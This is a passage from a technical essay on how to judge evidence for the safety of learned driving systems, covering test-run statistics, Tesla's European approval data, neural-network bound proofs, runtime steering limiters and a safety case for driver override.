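The same formula applies to people. All 18 of BMW's filmed drivers controlled the drifting car, which rules out only failure rates above 15%. To show that at least 90% of drivers can cope, as class C2 in ISO 26262 requires, a tester needs 29 drivers who all succeed. Class C1 requires 99%, which raises the number to 299.

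A test series that allows for failures must be longer. Excluding a 5% failure rate takes 59 runs with no failures, 93 with one and 124 with two. The tester must choose one of these lengths before starting, because otherwise a manufacturer could abandon the series at the first failure and begin again. A car that fails 5% of its runs has only a 5% chance of passing 59 in a row, but a 39% chance of doing so at least once in ten attempts.

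### The retest rule in Regulation 171

The original text of Regulation 171 asks for far fewer runs. A car passes a base test with two successes, and one failed run may be repeated. It can pass in two ways:

- It succeeds twice, with probability (1 − p)².
- It fails one of the first two runs and succeeds in the other and in the repeat, with probability 2p(1 − p)².

Adding these gives

P(pass) = (1 − p)² × (1 + 2p)

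A car that fails one run in five therefore has a 0.64 × 1.4, or about 90%, chance of passing. A car that fails half its runs still has a 50% chance. Because the rule allows one failure, a pass by itself excludes only failure rates above about 86%, which makes it weaker evidence than two clean runs.

UNECE uses the two runs to check the capability that the manufacturer has declared, for which the standard is 90% success. They would give a very poor estimate of a failure rate. A car that just meets the standard passes a test 97% of the time, so the rule seldom rejects a compliant car because of a chance event such as a gust of wind. The authority may also demand more runs, and it relies on the audit and the extended tests for situations that the base tests leave out. A car also has to pass several base tests. If it failed 20% of its runs in each of ten tests, it would have only a 33% chance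 of passing them all.

The defence depends on the manufacturer's evidence, but the regulation sets no minimum number of tests to support the 90% figure. Nine successes in ten tests would satisfy the wording, though at 95% confidence that result excludes only failure rates above 39%. An authority should ask for the number of tests as well as the percentage. With 29 tests and no failures, the manufacturer could support a success rate of at least 90% at the same confidence level.

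### Kilometres without a crash

For road driving, the tester counts distance instead of runs. If an event happens at a steady average rate r per kilometre, the chance of none in d kilometres is e^(−rd). Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper bound on r of about 3/d.

Press reports associate the Dutch approval of Tesla's system with 1.6 million km. The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla’s FSD Supervised* (2026) calls this European road data, while EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels* (2026) describes it as testing on public roads and closed tracks. The figure matches one in *Article 39*, Tesla's page of evidence for the European authorities, which reports that Tesla's engineering fleet drove 993,940 miles (1.6 million km) across Europe with the system on. Only about 158,000 of those miles were in the Netherlands. *Explanation of the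 type approval of FSD Supervised*, by the Dutch authority RDW, gives 1.8 million km of European driving and more than 1,000 test runs by RDW itself.

Tesla reports no collisions "due to FSD performance" over its 1.6 million km. For any event that did not happen in that distance, the bound is

3 / 1,600,000 km = one per 533,000 km

With RDW's 1.8 million km it would be one per 600,000 km.

Fatal crashes are far rarer than that. Ghalan and colleagues cite a calculation that uses a rate of one fatal crash per 662 million km of motorway driving, derived from German accident statistics. The bound from Tesla's test distance is about 1,240 times this rate. A system 100 times as deadly as ordinary motorway traffic would have had a 79% chance of covering 1.6 million km without a fatal crash.

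Matching the motorway figure would take about 2 billion km (three times 662 million km) without a fatal crash. The published figure is 6.62 billion km because the calculation allows for five fatal crashes and gives a car about twice as safe as average a reasonable chance of passing.

The motorway comparison is somewhat unfair to Tesla, since only about 55% of its test distance was on motorways. All German roads together had 3,375 fatal crashes in 709 billion km of driving in 2012, or one per 210 million km. Even with this rate, the test distance is too short by a factor of nearly 400.

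Customers cover the distance much faster. RDW reported in June 2026 that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km in the Netherlands since the approval in April "without any relevant incidents". That gives a bound of one incident per 8 million km, but only for incidents RDW counts as relevant. At the same pace, the cars would take about five years to drive the 630 million km needed for a comparison with one fatal crash per 210 million km.

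Mileage provides more evidence about minor collisions, which are common enough to expect in a test of this size. But based on Tesla's own collision rates for each type of road, European customers driving recent Teslas by hand would have had a 45% chance of covering the same distance without a minor collision.

### Which roads, and how many times

Both formulas assume that the runs are a random sample of the driving they are meant to represent. A tester who deliberately chooses hard cases can correct for this with importance sampling, but most test programmes lack the weights it requires.

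Tesla's tests on fixed routes show how much this matters. The company counts more than 230,000 scenario tests in six European cities, with no safety-critical events. Each test is an encounter with something like a roundabout or a crosswalk. For 230,000 encounters, the formula gives a bound of about one event in 77,000. But these encounters came from 611 drives on only six routes. In Barcelona, the cars drove the same route 184 times.

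The bound depends on what the tester counts as an independent trial:

| Unit counted | Number | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Encounter | 230,000 | 0.0013% of encounters |
| Drive | 611 | 0.49% of drives |
| Route | 6 | 39% of routes |

The last row is the relevant one for a seventh city, but it assumes the routes were chosen at random. Tesla chose them for their concentration of difficult situations and says they are not meant to be statistically representative. They may well be harder than average, but they provide no information about a kind of junction that none of the six has.

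Repeated runs on a test track have the same problem. If the target, the sunlight and the approach are nearly identical, the camera images are too, and a learned policy will probably do the same thing again. In the extreme case, a second clean run adds no evidence to the first, which excludes only failure rates above 95%.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that as failure-free runs accumulate, doubts about whether the runs are independent eventually undermine confidence in the system's reliability. A few isolated failures can allow confidence to grow again, possibly because a perfect record fits both a very reliable system and a set of runs that all repeat the first result, whereas scattered failures are evidence against the second possibility.

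The practical remedy is to spread the runs over different days, places, weather and cars, and to report how many of each there were. Sixty runs from 60 different days are much better evidence than 60 runs from a single afternoon.

### The driver's share of a clean record

Supervised mileage measures the driver and the policy together. Say the policy makes a mistake that would cause a crash once every 10,000 km, and a trained test driver misses one such mistake in 1,000. There will be one crash every 10 million km, and the team has an 85% chance of completing 1.6 million km without any. A customer who misses one mistake in 20 will crash every 200,000 km with exactly the same software. (The figures are invented.)

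Tesla lists no collisions for its engineering fleet's tests with the system on. It also lists none for the nearly twice as many miles, about 1.95 million, that the fleet's trained operators drove by hand in Europe to collect training data. The clean test record is therefore weak evidence that the policy itself drives well.

We can learn more about the policy from the fixed routes, because Tesla marks a test as failed whenever the safety driver has to take over. Its results add up to 2,267 failed tests, about 1% of the total, including 846 at traffic lights and 191 at stop signs, though one takeover may count in several categories. The same drives had no safety-critical events, largely because the safety drivers took over.

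Tesla argues that a supervised system should not be judged by its manoeuvres alone, because driver monitoring and the driver's ability to take over are part of the design. This is a good argument for a Level 2 car, since other road users are exposed to the car and driver together, and an authority wants to know how safe that combination is. But the argument holds only if the test drivers resemble customers, and Tesla's were certified drivers whom the company had trained.

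To separate the two contributions, the manufacturer can replay each takeover in a simulator without the driver's input. However, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) points out that this reconstruction depends on the model used, so the answer may be uncertain.

The type of failure matters too. In Salako and Muhammad's worked example, a safety monitor makes 50,000 decisions, with two needless interventions and two missed hazards. A log that recorded only "four failures" would not show this difference, and they find that even a cautious use of such coarse data can lead to dangerously optimistic claims. For driver interventions, the log should at least distinguish a correction that prevented harm from a precaution or an ordinary change of mind.

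### When the software changes

A test record also applies only to the software version that produced it. If a manufacturer drove 1.6 million km split equally among four successive versions, the latest version has only 400,000 km, which gives a bound of one event per 133,000 km.

*Certified Control* (2021) cites a requirement of 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, a fatality rate no worse than that of human drivers. It adds that any change to the code invalidates the statistical evidence. Applied literally, this rule would discard the whole test record after a change to the dashboard icons, but it is a sensible starting point after retraining, because changing the weights can alter the policy's response to any scene.

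RDW notes that the American and European versions of Tesla's system run different software and are not directly comparable, according to EVXL's *Tesla FSD Supervised Clears the Netherlands* (2026). The nearly 2 billion miles that Tesla's North American customers drove with the system in 2025 are therefore not direct evidence about the European version, even though the distance would seem sufficient.

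### Learning from near-misses

Because crashes are rare, testers often count more common events, such as hard braking or a small gap to another vehicle. If near-misses happen once every 10,000 km, a tester will see about 160 of them in 1.6 million km and can estimate their rate to within about 16%. To estimate the rate of fatal crashes from this, the tester has to assume a fixed ratio between them and near-misses. If there is one fatal crash for every 10,000 near-misses, the estimate is one per 100 million km. If there is one for every 1,000, it is one per 10 million km. The tester can't tell from the near-miss count which ratio is right.

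In Tesla's North American figures, taken at face value, the fall in emergency braking overstates the fall in crashes. Compared with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features, automatic emergency braking was 74 to 84% less frequent with the system on, depending on the type of road, but major collisions were only 40 to 69% less frequent. The comparison does not control for weather, time of day or traffic density, as Tesla acknowledges, and is part of a wider dispute over the company's safety data.

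Some crashes happen without any earlier near-miss that would show up in a count of braking events. In the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, neither the cars nor their drivers braked before impact. A policy that fails to detect an obstacle may drive smoothly until the car hits it.

Extreme-value methods use the size of each near-miss as well as the number. The tester records the smallest gap in every encounter, fits a curve to the closest ones and extends it to a gap of zero. Say the gap falls below 1 metre in 2% of lane changes, and in those cases it is on average 10 centimetres short of a metre. If the shortfalls follow an exponential curve, the probability of contact is

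0.02 × e^(−1/0.1) = 0.0000009

or about one in 1.1 million lane changes. Ten thousand lane changes without contact would by themselves give a bound of only 3 in 10,000.

The gain comes from assuming that the curve continues in the same way up to contact. Small errors also change the estimate considerably. With an average shortfall of 12 centimetres instead of 10, it becomes one in 208,000. And if the policy normally leaves a safe gap but occasionally fails to detect a motorcycle at all, the fitted curve describes only the encounters in which it did detect one. The method is therefore better suited to cases where a driver corrects a little too late than to cases where the policy misses an obstacle completely.

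### Starting from a prior belief

A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. In the simplest case, an assessor thinks the car fails on either 0.1% or 5% of runs. If the two rates seem equally likely before testing, the assessor needs 59 clean runs to become 95% confident that the rate is 0.1%. An assessor who starts 80% confident in the lower rate needs only 31.

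The assessor's opinion has replaced the other 28 runs. If the prior should have been 50%, 31 clean runs justify only 83% confidence. The prior therefore needs its own evidence, such as a design review or the record of a very similar system, and the assessor should set it before seeing the results.

Conservative Bayesian methods require the assessor to state only a few beliefs, then use the least favourable prior that fits them. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reports an example in which this reduces the fatality-free distance needed from 275 million to 69 million miles, which is still about 70 times what Tesla's engineering fleet drove in Europe.

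The same approach can give some weight to a driving record from earlier conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that has driven through a winter and now has to be assessed for summer. The assessor starts out 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one scenario in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises this to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Adding more winter driving soon makes little difference.

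The software in that example stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. A manufacturer that wants the same credit for a retrained policy would need evidence that the new weights are no worse than the old ones. That claim is harder to defend than the belief that summer is no worse than winter, which weather and traffic records support. A lower average error on recorded drives would not be enough, because a policy can improve on average and still make a rare but dangerous mistake.

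## Proving limits on what the policy can do

Unlike test runs and miles driven without incident, a proof covers every input in a stated set, including images that no camera has recorded. Engineers can prove a limit on the neural network itself, but so far only for small networks and simple sets of images. They can instead put a small component after the network to cap its commands, and prove the limit on that component.

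### Bound propagation

Bound propagation starts from a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that the network's output cannot leave. Take an invented network with one input *s*, the strength of fog from 0 (clear) to 1 (thick). It has two units, and its output *y* is a steering error in degrees:

h₁ = max(0, s)

h₂ = max(0, s − 0.5)

y = h₁ − 2 × h₂

Both are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. A tester who tries only clear air and thick fog will find no error, because *y* is 0 at both ends, but at a strength of 0.5 the error is 0.5 degrees.

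The simplest calculation bounds each unit separately. As *s* goes from 0 to 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 0.5. So *y* can't be more than 1 − 2 × 0 = 1 or less than 0 − 2 × 0.5 = −1. These bounds are correct but loose, since the true range is 0 to 0.5. The upper bound combines h₁ = 1 with h₂ = 0, and no fog strength produces both.

Splitting the input range into equal pieces, and bounding each piece separately, removes most of these impossible combinations:

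| Pieces | Calculated range of *y*, in degrees |
|---|---|
| 1 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 to 1 |
| 4 | −0.25 to 0.75 |
| 16 | −0.06 to 0.56 |

If the safe limit is 0.6 degrees, the network is safe, but of these four calculations only the one with 16 pieces proves it. A proof may therefore fail because the calculation was too coarse.

More refined methods track how each unit depends on the input. The widely used CROWN method encloses each ReLU between two straight lines. In the example, h₂ never exceeds s/2, so *y* is at least s − 2 × (s/2) = 0. This lower bound is exact without splitting the input range, and splitting the range once, at 0.5, makes the upper bound exact too.

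Splitting the input range takes little computation when there is only one input. But a small colour image of 84 by 28 pixels has 7,056 inputs, and halving the range of each would produce 2^7056 pieces. To keep the calculation manageable, engineers need a way to describe a large set of images with very few numbers.

### Steering networks in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan and colleagues found such a description for bad visibility. They used four small steering networks in the driving simulator CARLA, two for a highway loop and two for an arterial road with tighter corners. On each road, one network learned from clear images only and the other from clear, fog, night and low-sun images. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU units.

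At points along each route, the simulator rendered a clear image and a degraded one from exactly the same camera position. The images in between are blends:

image(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear)

One number now describes the whole family, so the calculation has to split only one range. Ghalan and colleagues used CROWN with that range split into 16 pieces at every point. When they tried four pieces, one bound was 1.07 times the limit.

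The limit is the constant steering error that would move a centred car 0.668 metres sideways, to the edge of its lane, in 1.85 seconds. At the test speed of 20 mph, that error is 0.84 degrees. Ghalan and colleagues chose 1.85 seconds to fit the laps on which cars began to leave the highway lane, then used the same figure on the arterial road.

They averaged the error over the route, because a brief error that soon reverses hardly affects the car's path, and divided the average by the limit. Any result beyond 1 in either direction fails. The fog may also have a different strength at each point, and a policy gets a certificate only if no combination of strengths takes the average past the limit. The arterial route has 133 points, so trying ten strengths at each would mean 10^133 combinations. Bounding them all takes a few minutes on one graphics processor. (A certificate here means a successful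 proof, not permission to use the car on a road.)

Each network also drove three laps in each condition. Excluding the clear-weather cases, where the deviation is zero by definition, the proof and the driving agreed in 10 of the 12 cases. The networks kept to their lane in all five certified cases and left it in five of the seven cases where a certificate was refused.

The most interesting of those failures was that of the arterial policy trained only on clear images, which left its lane on every lap in fog. Its average error at full strength was 0.69 times the limit, so it would have passed a calculation for that strength alone. At a strength of 0.41, the average was 1.01 times the limit. The difference was much larger in low sun, where the average was 0.37 times the limit at full strength and 1.87 times the limit at a strength of 0.60.

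Both disagreements concern the other arterial policy, which was trained on all four conditions. It drove cleanly in fog and at night but didn't get a certificate for either. Its average error stayed within the limit at every strength applied uniformly to the whole route, but Ghalan and colleagues found patterns of strengths, varying from point to point, that raised it to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. These patterns are real counterexamples within the stated set, so a more precise calculation wouldn't have produced a certificate. They are unlikely on a road, though, because the points are about 14 metres apart and the fog would have to thicken and thin at exactly the points that raise the error.

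### How far to trust the certificates

Ghalan and colleagues attribute the fog failure to the higher error at intermediate strengths. However, the car drove its laps in full-strength fog, where the average error was within the limit, so the result at 0.41 cannot by itself explain why the car left its lane. A local error hidden by the average is a more likely cause, but nobody has yet driven the intermediate strengths to check.

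An average could hide a dangerous error. Suppose the error is five times the limit at two neighbouring points and zero at the other 131. The average is 10/133, or 0.075, of the limit, so the policy gets its certificate, but an error five times the limit takes the car out of its lane in 0.83 seconds. Errors to the left on one half of the route also cancel errors to the right on the other half. Ghalan and colleagues tried judging each policy by its worst image, but this rejected policies that drove cleanly. Averaging over a few seconds at a time might work better, though it would need points closer together.

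The certificate also covers only the change in steering caused by bad visibility, not how well the policy steers to begin with. The arterial policy trained on all conditions has a certificate for low sun, yet it used its entire 0.668-metre margin there, to the nearest centimetre. At night the same policy was refused a certificate, although it stayed within 30 centimetres of the lane centre.

The figure of 1.01 depends heavily on the 1.85 seconds, because the drift from a steady error grows with the square of the time. It would be just below 1 at 1.84 seconds, and 0.66 at the 1.5 seconds often assumed for a surprised driver. The patterns that made the other policy lose its certificates would also fall within the limit at 1.5 seconds. The low-sun result is less sensitive to this time, since its figure of 1.87 would still be about 1.23 at 1.5 seconds.

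A blend may also differ from real fog, which hides distant objects more than near ones. If thick fog leaves 5% of the contrast of a lane line 100 metres away, fog half as dense leaves about 22%, but a half-strength blend leaves 52.5%. So an image of real half-density fog may not belong to the proved set. Ghalan and colleagues had some evidence of how much this can matter. They first tried a physical formula for fog, and its images looked reasonably like the simulator's, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images than to the simulator's. They left rain out because the simulator draws it with random elements that a blend of two images cannot represent.

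The driving task was also simple, because the networks only steered, at a constant 20 mph (32 km/h), and arterial intersections were left out. At 110 km/h, the permitted error would be about 0.07 degrees instead of 0.84.

### Why the method doesn't reach production policies

Alpamayo 1, a driving model that NVIDIA released for researchers, has 10 billion parameters, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*. TechSpot mentions smaller versions for practical use, so the network in a car may have far fewer. Parameters (mostly weights) can't be compared directly with ReLU units, but even if every unit in Ghalan's largest network had 1,000 weights, the total would be about 100 million, a hundredth of Alpamayo 1's parameter count. The highway networks also received images of only 2,352 pixels, while a single frame from one Tesla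 camera has about five million.

Depth is a difficulty as well as size. Ghalan and colleagues found that deeper networks had bounds 2.3 to 3.7 times as wide as those of shallower networks with the same number of units. They got round this by training small, shallow networks to copy a larger one. A manufacturer could do the same, but the proof would apply only to the copy, so the copy would have to drive the car. Small copies can also be hard to train. Ghalan and colleagues trained 16 more networks on the arterial road in all four conditions, and none passed a stricter driving test.

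Faster computers may help with size, though it is less clear how they would help with describing the inputs. A computer can work with a set such as "every blend of these two images", but nobody has an equivalent description for every image that contains a motorcycle, or every arrangement of traffic cones beside old paint. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) concludes that complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible, and recommends enforcing safety limits while the system runs.

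### Runtime limiters

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes a common design for enforcing such limits. A high-performance controller without safety guarantees normally drives, a simple, safe controller serves as backup, and a monitor switches between them. Engineers then need to verify the monitor and the simple controller, but not the high-performance controller. NVIDIA uses a similar arrangement in its software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA, where a learned system does the core driving and a conventional one runs in parallel to provide "safety guardrails". A tester would need to know which quantities those guardrails limit.

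The monitor can decide when to intervene by calculating each nearby vehicle's reachable set, meaning all the positions the vehicle could occupy at a given time. Suppose a motorcycle is 12 metres behind the car and closing at 6 m/s. If the rider can accelerate at 4 m/s² or brake at 8 m/s², then in two seconds the motorcycle may be anywhere from 16 metres behind the car to 8 metres ahead. The monitor allows a lane change only if the car would stay clear of that stretch.

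These sets grow quickly. After four seconds the stretch is 96 metres long instead of 24, and a car that had to avoid all of it might never change lanes. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) handles this by letting the car follow an optimistic plan as long as a safe fallback path will still exist at the next step. The guarantee holds only if the car starts in a safe state with a fallback available and the reachable sets include every possible movement. In practice, the method assumes that other road users obey traffic rules, so a rider who breaks one could be outside the calculated set.

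Calculating reachable sets used to require slow preparation before the drive. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (Gould, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate them during the drive using ranges of numbers, much as in the fog example. In a racing simulation, this reduced safety violations by more than 99%.

Safe-distance rules are simpler. The best known, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), set minimum distances lengthwise and sideways between vehicles. As *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains, a situation counts as dangerous only when two vehicles are too close in both directions, and the car must then make a prescribed response, such as braking. A motorcycle alongside in the next lane therefore doesn't count as dangerous until the car starts to move toward it.

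UNECE's rule on gaps for lane changes could serve as a limiter in the same way. With the car at 30 m/s and the motorcycle closing at 6 m/s, the rule requires a gap of about 44 metres. The motorcycle is 12 metres behind, so the limiter would keep the car in its lane whatever the policy commanded. If the sensors detect nothing behind, the rule assumes a fast vehicle at the far end of their range, but this does not guard against a motorcycle within range that the sensors have missed.

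### A worked limit with a barrier function

A control barrier function expresses safety as a margin, *h*, which is positive while the car is safe. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the basic theory. In the version that *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes, the margin may shrink by no more than a set fraction γ at each step:

h_next ≥ (1 − γ) × h

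Suppose a car is travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary lorry 82.5 metres ahead, and can brake at 5 m/s². The margin is the room left over if it started to brake now:

h = 82.5 − 25² / (2 × 5) = 20 m

With γ = 0.08 and steps of 0.1 seconds, the next margin must be at least 18.4 metres. The car will be 80 metres from the lorry by then, so its speed *v* has to satisfy

80 − v² / 10 ≥ 18.4

which gives at most 24.8 m/s. If the policy asks to hold 25 m/s, the limiter replaces the request with braking at about 1.8 m/s². With γ = 0.55 the margin may fall to 9 metres in one step, and the limiter does nothing yet.

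All this holds only if the car can brake as hard as assumed. On a wet road where it can manage only 3 m/s², the car needs 104 metres to stop and will hit the lorry unless it steers round. The limiter still calculates a margin of 20 metres because it uses the assumed braking.

Borquez and Fisac (2026), in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, tested this weakness with a learned policy in a simulation of small racing cars. They built the limiter for normal grip, then reduced the grip without adjusting the limiter:

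| Limiter | Crashes in 60 laps, normal grip | Crashes in 60 laps, low grip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 60 |
| Permissive (γ = 0.55) | 0 | 10 |
| Cautious (γ = 0.08) | 0 | 0 |
| Varies with the policy's confidence | 0 | 0 |

When the track had the assumed grip, the guarantee held for a policy that crashed on three laps out of four without a limiter. The cautious limiter had no crashes on the slippery track either, but the guarantee did not apply there. The limiter in the last row becomes more cautious when the policy's input looks unfamiliar, and it was slightly faster than the cautious one. It could not detect the loss of grip. It slowed the car at sharp corners because the policy had not trained on them, and these happened to be where grip mattered most. It might stay permissive on a familiar bend with black ice.

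Giving the limiter several fallback manoeuvres to choose from may also help. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates a library of them at each step and chooses among those that remain safe. In simulations that included motorway driving with sudden changes in grip, this was safer than the comparison methods and took milliseconds to compute.

### What limiters do to learned planners

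*AutoAgent0* (2026) shows what a limiter costs in simulated traffic. Its authors left a learned planner unchanged and added components around it. The first addition was a set of rules that rejected unsafe paths:

| Version | Collisions per route | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner alone | 0.445 | 63.4% |
| With rules that reject unsafe paths | 0.095 | 60.0% |
| With better detection as well | 0.050 | 74.0% |
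| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 0.145 | 83.4% |
| The same, with perfect information about the scene | 0.110 | 90.3% |

The rules prevented nearly four-fifths of the collisions, but the car finished fewer routes because it often stopped and had no alternative plan. In a separate comparison, an RSS limiter that braked when the car got too close reduced successful routes from 63.8% to 55.6%. Recovery manoeuvres got the car moving again but increased collisions. They also depended on a language model that takes seconds to respond, and a car at 110 km/h travels 31 metres every second.

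More stops may be acceptable in a supervised car than in a driverless one, since the driver can steer round whatever the limiter stopped for. This helps on city streets, but on a motorway, needless braking endangers the car behind, and a driver who has seen the limiter brake for no reason may switch the system off.

Better detection improved both safety and progress, and perfect information improved them further, so the rules depend on an accurate list of objects. Limiters based on distances and speeds are also not designed to catch a policy that misreads a direction or reacts to something that isn't there, as *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) points out. For example, a car that turns the wrong way into an empty one-way street still keeps a safe distance from other road users. Guan and colleagues still list runtime safety among the open problems of learned driving.

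### Capping the steering to keep the car controllable

When a driver is supervising the car, the limiter only has to keep the policy's errors small enough for the driver to correct, not make every journey safe. According to the earlier calculation, a driver who reacts within 1.5 seconds can keep a centred car in a 3.5-metre lane if the error in sideways acceleration stays below about 0.48 m/s².

A cap that tight on all steering would rule out most bends, so a better one limits how far the command may differ from what the lane requires. For a bend of radius *R* taken at speed *v*, the sideways acceleration *a* must satisfy

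v² / R − 0.48 ≤ a ≤ v² / R + 0.48

In the earlier 600-metre bend, which requires a lateral acceleration of 1.56 m/s² at 110 km/h, the limiter allows commands from 1.08 to 2.04 m/s². The lower limit also helps when the policy fails to steer. If the policy holds the wheel straight as the bend begins, the limiter raises the command to 1.08 m/s², and the driver has the usual 1.5 seconds to add the remaining 0.48 m/s².

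The proof is short. If the command is below the lower limit, the limiter sends the lower limit; if it is above the upper limit, the limiter sends the upper limit; otherwise the limiter sends the command unchanged. The result lies between the limits for every possible command, whether the policy has 5,000 units or 10 billion parameters. The reviewer mostly has to check details such as how the limiter handles invalid numbers. In many programming languages, testing whether a "not a number" value is above or below a limit returns false, so a carelessly written limiter can let the value through.

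The manufacturer can then argue for controllability in three steps. The proof shows that the error stays within a limit, tests with ordinary drivers show that they can correct errors up to that limit, and fault injection shows that the steering motor follows the capped command. This argument doesn't require predicting how the policy will respond to a particular scene.

But it requires the right value of *R*. Suppose old paint at roadworks curves left with a radius of 600 metres while the actual lane goes straight. A limiter that takes *R* from the paint will allow only lateral accelerations of 1.08 to 2.04 m/s² to the left. Even if the policy correctly commands zero, the limiter will steer the car out of its lane in 1.1 seconds.

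The limiter should therefore get its lane estimate from a source that doesn't share the policy's mistakes, such as a map combined with a separate sensor. If the two estimates disagree, the limiter can warn the driver and gradually withdraw the assistance. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies a similar idea to perception by pairing learned detection with safety-oriented detection. The tester should then try scenes where both estimates are likely to be wrong, such as new roadworks, which may be missing from the map and hard to interpret from camera images.

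The argument also holds only if the car is roughly centred. If the car is 30 centimetres closer to the line, the largest correctable error drops from 0.48 to about 0.29 m/s². A steering cap also doesn't protect against a policy that fails to brake.

### Emergency swerves

The same cap would prevent the policy from swerving hard when it needs to. If a pallet falls from a lorry on a motorway, the car may have to move two metres sideways to miss it. At 110 km/h, with a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s², this takes 1.2 seconds and 35 metres. At 0.48 m/s² it takes 2.9 seconds and 88 metres. Braking to a stop at 8 m/s² takes 58 metres, so if the pallet is 50 metres away, a car that can only brake will hit it at about 42 km/h.

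A fixed cap blocks hard swerves that would avoid a crash as well as mistaken ones, so whether it helps depends on how often each occurs. Suppose the policy swerves hard by mistake once every million kilometres, and a third of those swerves cause a crash because the driver fails to correct them. Suppose it also needs to swerve hard to avoid a crash once every 5 million kilometres. Over 15 million kilometres, the cap prevents five crashes and causes three. If the policy improves so that it swerves by mistake only once every 5 million kilometres, the cap prevents one crash and still causes three. These figures are invented, and manufacturers are unlikely to know the real ones before the car is on sale.

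UNECE doesn't require a swerve, because braking can satisfy the duty to aim to avoid a collision or make it less severe. But under Regulation 171, a lane change may add up to 1.5 m/s² of lateral acceleration to what the curve requires, and a passenger car may exceed 3 m/s² in its lane if, among other conditions, it informs the driver and stays controllable.

The limiter therefore needs wider limits for some manoeuvres and a way to select them. If the policy can select them by reporting a lane change, a mistaken report could lift the tight cap. For a lane change that the driver requests, the indicator lever is a good switch because the policy cannot move it. For an emergency swerve, the limiter could widen the limits only after a separate sensor confirms both the obstacle and the free space beside it.

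UNECE's Regulation 157, on Level 3 lane keeping, provides a useful standard for that case. The system may cross a lane line to avoid a collision only if it has enough information about what is in front, beside and behind, and the manoeuvre must be at least as safe as braking. A manufacturer that cannot meet this standard in a supervised car would do better to keep the tight cap, have the car brake, and leave any swerving to the driver.

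### Whether a limiter may outrank the driver

A limiter that can overrule the learned policy could also overrule the driver. At Level 3, Regulation 157 allows the system to reduce or suppress the driver's input if it detects that the input creates an imminent risk of collision, and the car must record that it did so. The system may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. This is reasonable when the driver may have been reading a moment earlier and grabs the wheel without looking.

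Regulation 171 has no such exception for supervised systems. A limiter would sometimes do better than the driver, for example when the driver pulls out without noticing a motorcycle. But the driver of a Level 2 car is there to correct what the sensors miss, and a limiter that can overrule the driver could block those corrections. Suppose it wrongly detects a motorcycle on the left and misses a pallet ahead. If the driver steers left to avoid the pallet, the limiter would steer the car back into it.

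The manufacturer can avoid the conflict by placing the limiter between the policy and the priority logic, so that it never changes the driver's input. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) applies this principle to a blended design, in which the limiter adjusts only the automation's share of the control and leaves the human's command unchanged. The limiter always permits the automation to give no assistance. If the limiter detects a motorcycle on the side the driver is steering towards, it can still sound a warning or vibrate the wheel.

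A tester can check whether the cap restricts the driver by using a steering robot on a closed track. With the cap set to 0.48 m/s² and the policy holding the lane, the robot turns the wheel hard enough to produce 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration in manual driving. If the car reaches 3 m/s², the cap isn't restricting the driver. If it stops at 0.48 m/s², the manufacturer has put the limiter on the wrong side of the priority logic. The tester should repeat the run while sending the limiter a false obstacle on the side the robot is steering towards, because a hidden veto of the driver's steering would show up only then.

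## Judging the evidence at approval

Tests with steering robots, trials with surprised drivers and a proof about a limiter each support part of the claim that a driver can override the car. An approval authority has to decide whether together they support the whole claim. The usual tool is a safety case, a document that states the claim, the reasons for believing it, the evidence for each reason and the assumptions behind it.

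### A safety case for the override

Suppose a hypothetical car has hands-free steering and the kind of limiter described earlier. The main claim is that the driver can override the steering at any time while the system is keeping the car in its lane, and early enough to stay in the lane. This is true if four smaller claims are true.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The car gives way within a quarter of a second to a push of 50 N (authority) | Code review, model checking, 360 robot runs, injected faults | Cars on sale run the same software as the test car |
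| The steering error never exceeds 0.48 m/s² (controllability) | Proof about the limiter, injected faults | The limiter has the right lane, and the car is near the middle of it |
| An attentive driver can correct an error of that size (controllability) | 29 ordinary drivers, surprised without a warning, all stayed in the lane | Customers react like the people tested |
| The driver is attentive when the error begins (engagement): **weakest link** | Trials of the driver monitor with 20 people | Drivers who look at the road are paying attention to it |

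An assessor can find the weakest part of the argument by asking how each claim could be false while all its evidence stayed the same. A software update could break the override after the tests, but comparing version numbers would reveal the update. Old lane markings at roadworks could make the limiter misjudge the lane position, which is more serious, though a second source for that position reduces the risk. Testing 29 drivers can't rule out a failure rate of up to 10%, and testing more people would lower that figure.

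The weakness in the claim about driver attention is harder to fix. More trials of the same kind would not help, because the monitor cannot detect when the driver's mind is wandering.

Doubts about separate claims also add up. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the four, the chance that all four are true may be as low as

1 − 4 × 0.05 = 80%

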